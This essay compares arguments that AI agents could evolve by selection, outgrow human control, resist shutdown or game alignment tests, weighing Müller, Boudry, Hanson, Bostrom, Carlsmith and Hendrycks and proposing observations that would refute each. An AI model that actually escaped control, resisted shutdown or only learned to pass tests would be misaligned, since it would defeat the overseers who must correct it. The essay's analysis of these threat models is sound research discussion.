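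Assadi's wording varies too. In his abstract, he finds it difficult to see how anyone could prevent an evolutionary future without at least one of his three conditions, but later he writes that it would be impossible. His minimum probability for such a future depends on the stronger claim. With even odds at each step, the minimum is 12.5 per cent, but it falls to 8.75 per cent for a reader who sees a 30 per cent chance of avoiding such a future in some other way. Assadi also sets aside the chance that humanity first dies out or loses power to uncontrolled AIs. If that chance is 20 per cent, the minimum falls further, to 7 per cent.

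Müller and colleagues are much more certain about what uncontrolled evolution would produce than about when it might start. They say that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to" cheating and parasitism even in very simple systems. They write in their reply to Boudry that everyone should speak about timing with "restrained confidence". A reader can accept the first claim and still doubt that the danger is near, which is roughly Boudry's position.

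### From "may soon emerge" to "inevitable"

According to the headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, the PNAS study found that "it's inevitable for autonomous systems to follow the path of Darwinian evolution". The word "inevitable" came from Steels, whom the article quotes as finding it inevitable that AI development "will eventually tap into" the power of evolution.

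Developers already use that power when they generate many versions of a prompt and keep the best, but they control the copying. Steels's sentence could therefore be true even if people stay in charge permanently, whereas the phrase "autonomous systems" in the headline suggests that they won't.

Müller told the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that he hoped regulations would be in place before evolvable AI took off, so he probably doesn't think it is unstoppable. TechRadar's article ends by calling the study "a warning, not a prediction", but readers who see only the headline will miss this.

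The article also argues that AI will escape human control, much as bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics. Boudry points out that people eradicated smallpox, so evolution does not always defeat control. But he adds that smallpox is the only infectious disease they have eradicated after centuries of trying.

### The dispute over a "Wuhan moment"

In their April paper, Müller and colleagues described self-replication and uncontrolled evolution, then asked, "Are we getting closer to a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions?" Boudry took this as a claim that such a moment was close and called it overblown, because the COVID-19 virus had a long history of evolution in wild animals and AI has no such history.

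Müller and colleagues replied that he had misinterpreted them. The similarity they meant was that experts already knew how new diseases could pass from animals to people, and that stricter regulation could have made this less likely.

Boudry replies that he may have misread them but finds the new explanation puzzling. He argues that a ban on markets selling exotic animals would have lowered the risk without removing it. He also doubts that experts knew every route, since many had expected the next pandemic to be influenza.

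The original question was about getting closer, so Boudry had good reason to think it was about timing, but his objection answers only that reading. People may be able to prevent a danger whether it is near or far. An analogy with a pandemic can be apt in one respect and misleading in another, so a fair critic has to identify which respect the author meant.

### Whom Hanson counts as descendants

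In *What the Future Holds*, on Bet On It, Bryan Caplan describes a conversation in which he and Hanson almost completely agreed. Hanson's summary was that most creatures recognisably descended from us will consume little more than they need to survive, though the tiny fraction of "future humans who are not robots" might stay rich. In Caplan's "Hanson-English translation", humans stay rich, but intelligent machines vastly outnumber them and earn only enough to keep running.

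Hanson's summary, unlike Caplan's, counts robots as future humans. Someone who takes "descendants" to mean children and grandchildren could therefore think that Hanson expects their families to be poor. Counting robots also changes averages. If 10 billion people each consume 100 units a year and 10 trillion machines each consume 1, including the machines lowers average consumption from 100 to about 1.1, even though no person has become poorer.

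Caplan is clearer than Hanson about who would be poor, but also more confident. Hanson wrote that the people who are not robots "might well manage" to keep a high standard of living, whereas Caplan writes that humans "will continue to have" one.

### Fitness and merit

Bostrom warns against thinking that agents which outgrow eudaemonic ones deserve the world's resources because they are fitter. He imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that would not make the outcome good.

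Fitness also depends on the environment. Carlsmith remarks that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, so there is no single scale of competitiveness. Winning therefore doesn't show merit, because a change of environment can change the winner even when the competitors stay the same.

Assadi accepts that fitness and goodness may be correlated, since the world contains many good things and is largely a product of evolution. But he sees no reason to assume a perfect correlation without a further moral argument. Carlsmith's extreme example of someone who unites the two is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who saw evolution as moving towards God. Such a view might be right, but a lineage's growth rate is not evidence for it.

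The opposite mistake is to assume that whatever wins must be bad. Carlsmith admits that "locusts" is "a biasing label", because it makes the agents sound like pests, and he suggests "power maximizer" instead. He closes his talk with Louise Glück's poem "Witchgrass", in which a weed tells a gardener that it is not the enemy. Nobody knows how much joy or knowledge such agents would have, and a neutral name makes it easier to ask.

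### What is selected, by whom and for how long

A prediction that "AIs" will become selfish is hard to assess until its author says what would be selected. The technologist Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, notes that selection in AI development acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that struggle to survive. One product may start dozens of models for a single task and shut them all down afterward. If a company keeps the training method that produced the most useful models, the method spreads even though each model runs only briefly. Selection of this kind doesn't directly favor models that resist being shut down, though it might if agents kept their memories and passed them on to copies.

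It can also be unclear who is doing the selecting. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for a stronger drug. Boudry says the same reasoning would imply that poodles manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs, and he thinks it adds nothing to the ordinary explanation that growers chose what they wanted.

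One way to settle such a case is to ask what would happen if the selectors changed their minds. A grower can choose to breed beets with less sugar, but a company that chooses to breed more cautious AI agents may lose its customers to a rival, so it is much less free to choose.

It also matters which people or agents are the customers. When a questioner suggested to Carlsmith that markets reward goodness because they give people what they want, he replied that markets do this in proportion to how much money people have. If unconscious machines owned most of the wealth, a market could work perfectly and mostly produce paperclips and staples.

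Claims about different periods need different evidence. Five uneventful years would count somewhat against Müller and colleagues, who say "soon", but hardly at all against Carlsmith, who sets aside the next hundred years.

"Losing" has several meanings too. When Carlsmith says that humans cannot compete, he means as workers, not that human values must lose. Bostrom counts a shrinking share of the world's resources as losing, even for agents that never die out. Boudry's point that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts therefore addresses extinction but not Bostrom's concern, because a host can survive while its parasites take most of its food.

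### The same standard for critics

Some of the critics' claims are also stronger than their evidence. Boudry writes that AIs will not evolve selfish or domineering traits unless people let them reproduce without any supervision. In the arithmetic market that charged for tokens, people controlled all the copying, yet the agents that spread were cheap and nearly useless to their buyers. This contradicts Boudry's claim if "selfish" describes behaviour, but not if it means a drive to dominate, which those agents showed no sign of having.

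Boudry also bases an argument on present language models, which he says want nothing and will wait forever if nobody asks them anything. One reader replied that this was true of chatbots, but that newer agents pursue goals for longer and longer periods. Today's docile products are good evidence about what companies breed while they control copying, but much weaker evidence about what would spread once nobody controlled it, as feral animals and plants suggest.

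Boudry's best historical evidence is the decades-long contest between malware and antivirus software, which has never led to a true catastrophe. But malware has mostly relied on human programmers for new ideas. Boudry also notes an exception to his claim about hosts and parasites, since prehistoric humans drove several large animals to extinction. He thinks feral AIs would do less well because they would face domesticated AIs instead of slow-witted prey. This reply is reasonable as long as the domesticated AIs are about as capable as the feral ones and stay loyal.

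Other critics cite present wealth as evidence against a Malthusian future, but Assadi points out that this wealth may be a brief interlude between two Malthusian periods.

Assadi makes a similar point about customs that seem to be a competitive disadvantage. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear is generally safer and the restrictions probably make these countries less competitive. He suggests that such customs survive partly because technology changes too fast for selection to remove them. An institution that raises annual growth by one percentage point, and starts with 1 per cent of the world's resources, would have only about 1.3 per cent after 30 years. If a new technology then made a different institution the best one, selection would have to start again.

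This explains why an evolutionary future could still come, but it also shows that the prediction depends on technological progress slowing down and staying slow for long enough. Assadi accepts that trends that have lasted hundreds of years may well continue for some time, and that the biologist Paul Ehrlich and others were badly wrong to predict imminent Malthusian disasters.

### Whether the arguments could be proved wrong

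Hendrycks defends predictions about unknown future AIs by noting that people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity. But anyone can check an eclipse prediction because it gives a date, whereas no number of failures can disprove a claim that selection will prevail "eventually."

There is also a danger of circularity. If "fittest" just means whatever spread most, then the fittest always spread. Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which says:

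`change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w_mean + E(w Δz) / w_mean`

Here z is an agent's trait, w is how many copies it leaves, and Δz is how much those copies differ from it on average. The first part of the equation measures selection, and the second measures changes during copying. The equation is true by definition, so it fits every outcome, and only the numbers put into it can be right or wrong.

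Suppose half of all agents are honest, and each honest agent leaves one copy while each dishonest agent leaves 1.2. Selection alone would cut the honest share from 50 to 45.5 per cent in one generation. But if developers retrain a tenth of the dishonest agents' copies to be honest, the second part of the equation adds 5.5 percentage points, bringing the honest share to 50.9 per cent. It eventually settles at 60 per cent, even though dishonest agents always leave more copies. Hendrycks and Boudry in effect disagree about which part of the equation will be larger, and researchers could measure that.

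The arguments are therefore flexible, but more specific versions of them could fail. The following observations would count against them:

- **Hendrycks:** AI agents with strict rules keep gaining customers from equally skilled and equally cheap agents with loose ones, even where nobody enforces the law.
- **Müller and colleagues:** Agents copy themselves in an open environment for thousands of generations, with plenty of variation, and no cheats or parasites appear.
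- **Hanson:** Copying workers stays cheap and unrestricted for many doublings of the population, yet wages remain far above the cost of running a copy.
- **Bostrom:** Owners who can freely edit digital minds find that the most productive ones still have friendships, play and art.
- **Carlsmith:** Physicists show that burning extra resources gives colonists no useful gain in speed, or agents that want power for its own sake do no better than agents that want it for something else.
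- **Boudry:** Companies select for docility, but each new version of their agents is harder to shut down than the last.

There is already some evidence on the first of these. Will Rinehart, whom Boudry cites, argues that competition has pushed companies towards better-behaved models, which score higher on alignment tests. This counts against Hendrycks's argument if the tests measure how models behave in use, but much less if the models have only become better at passing them.

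Bostrom's argument is especially hard to refute because he claims so little. A single counterexample would not restore confidence that evolution will go well. But because his claim is so limited, it also gives no grounds for thinking that evolution will go badly.

Some of these tests would become possible if developers kept the records of descent that Rana and Singh recommend. Researchers could then count how many copies each variant left, see which traits the copies kept, and work out how much of any change was due to selection. Rana and Singh also propose that regulators ask of each AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They mention Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. That gives it variation and lasting changes, but a single agent that improves itself is not yet a population.
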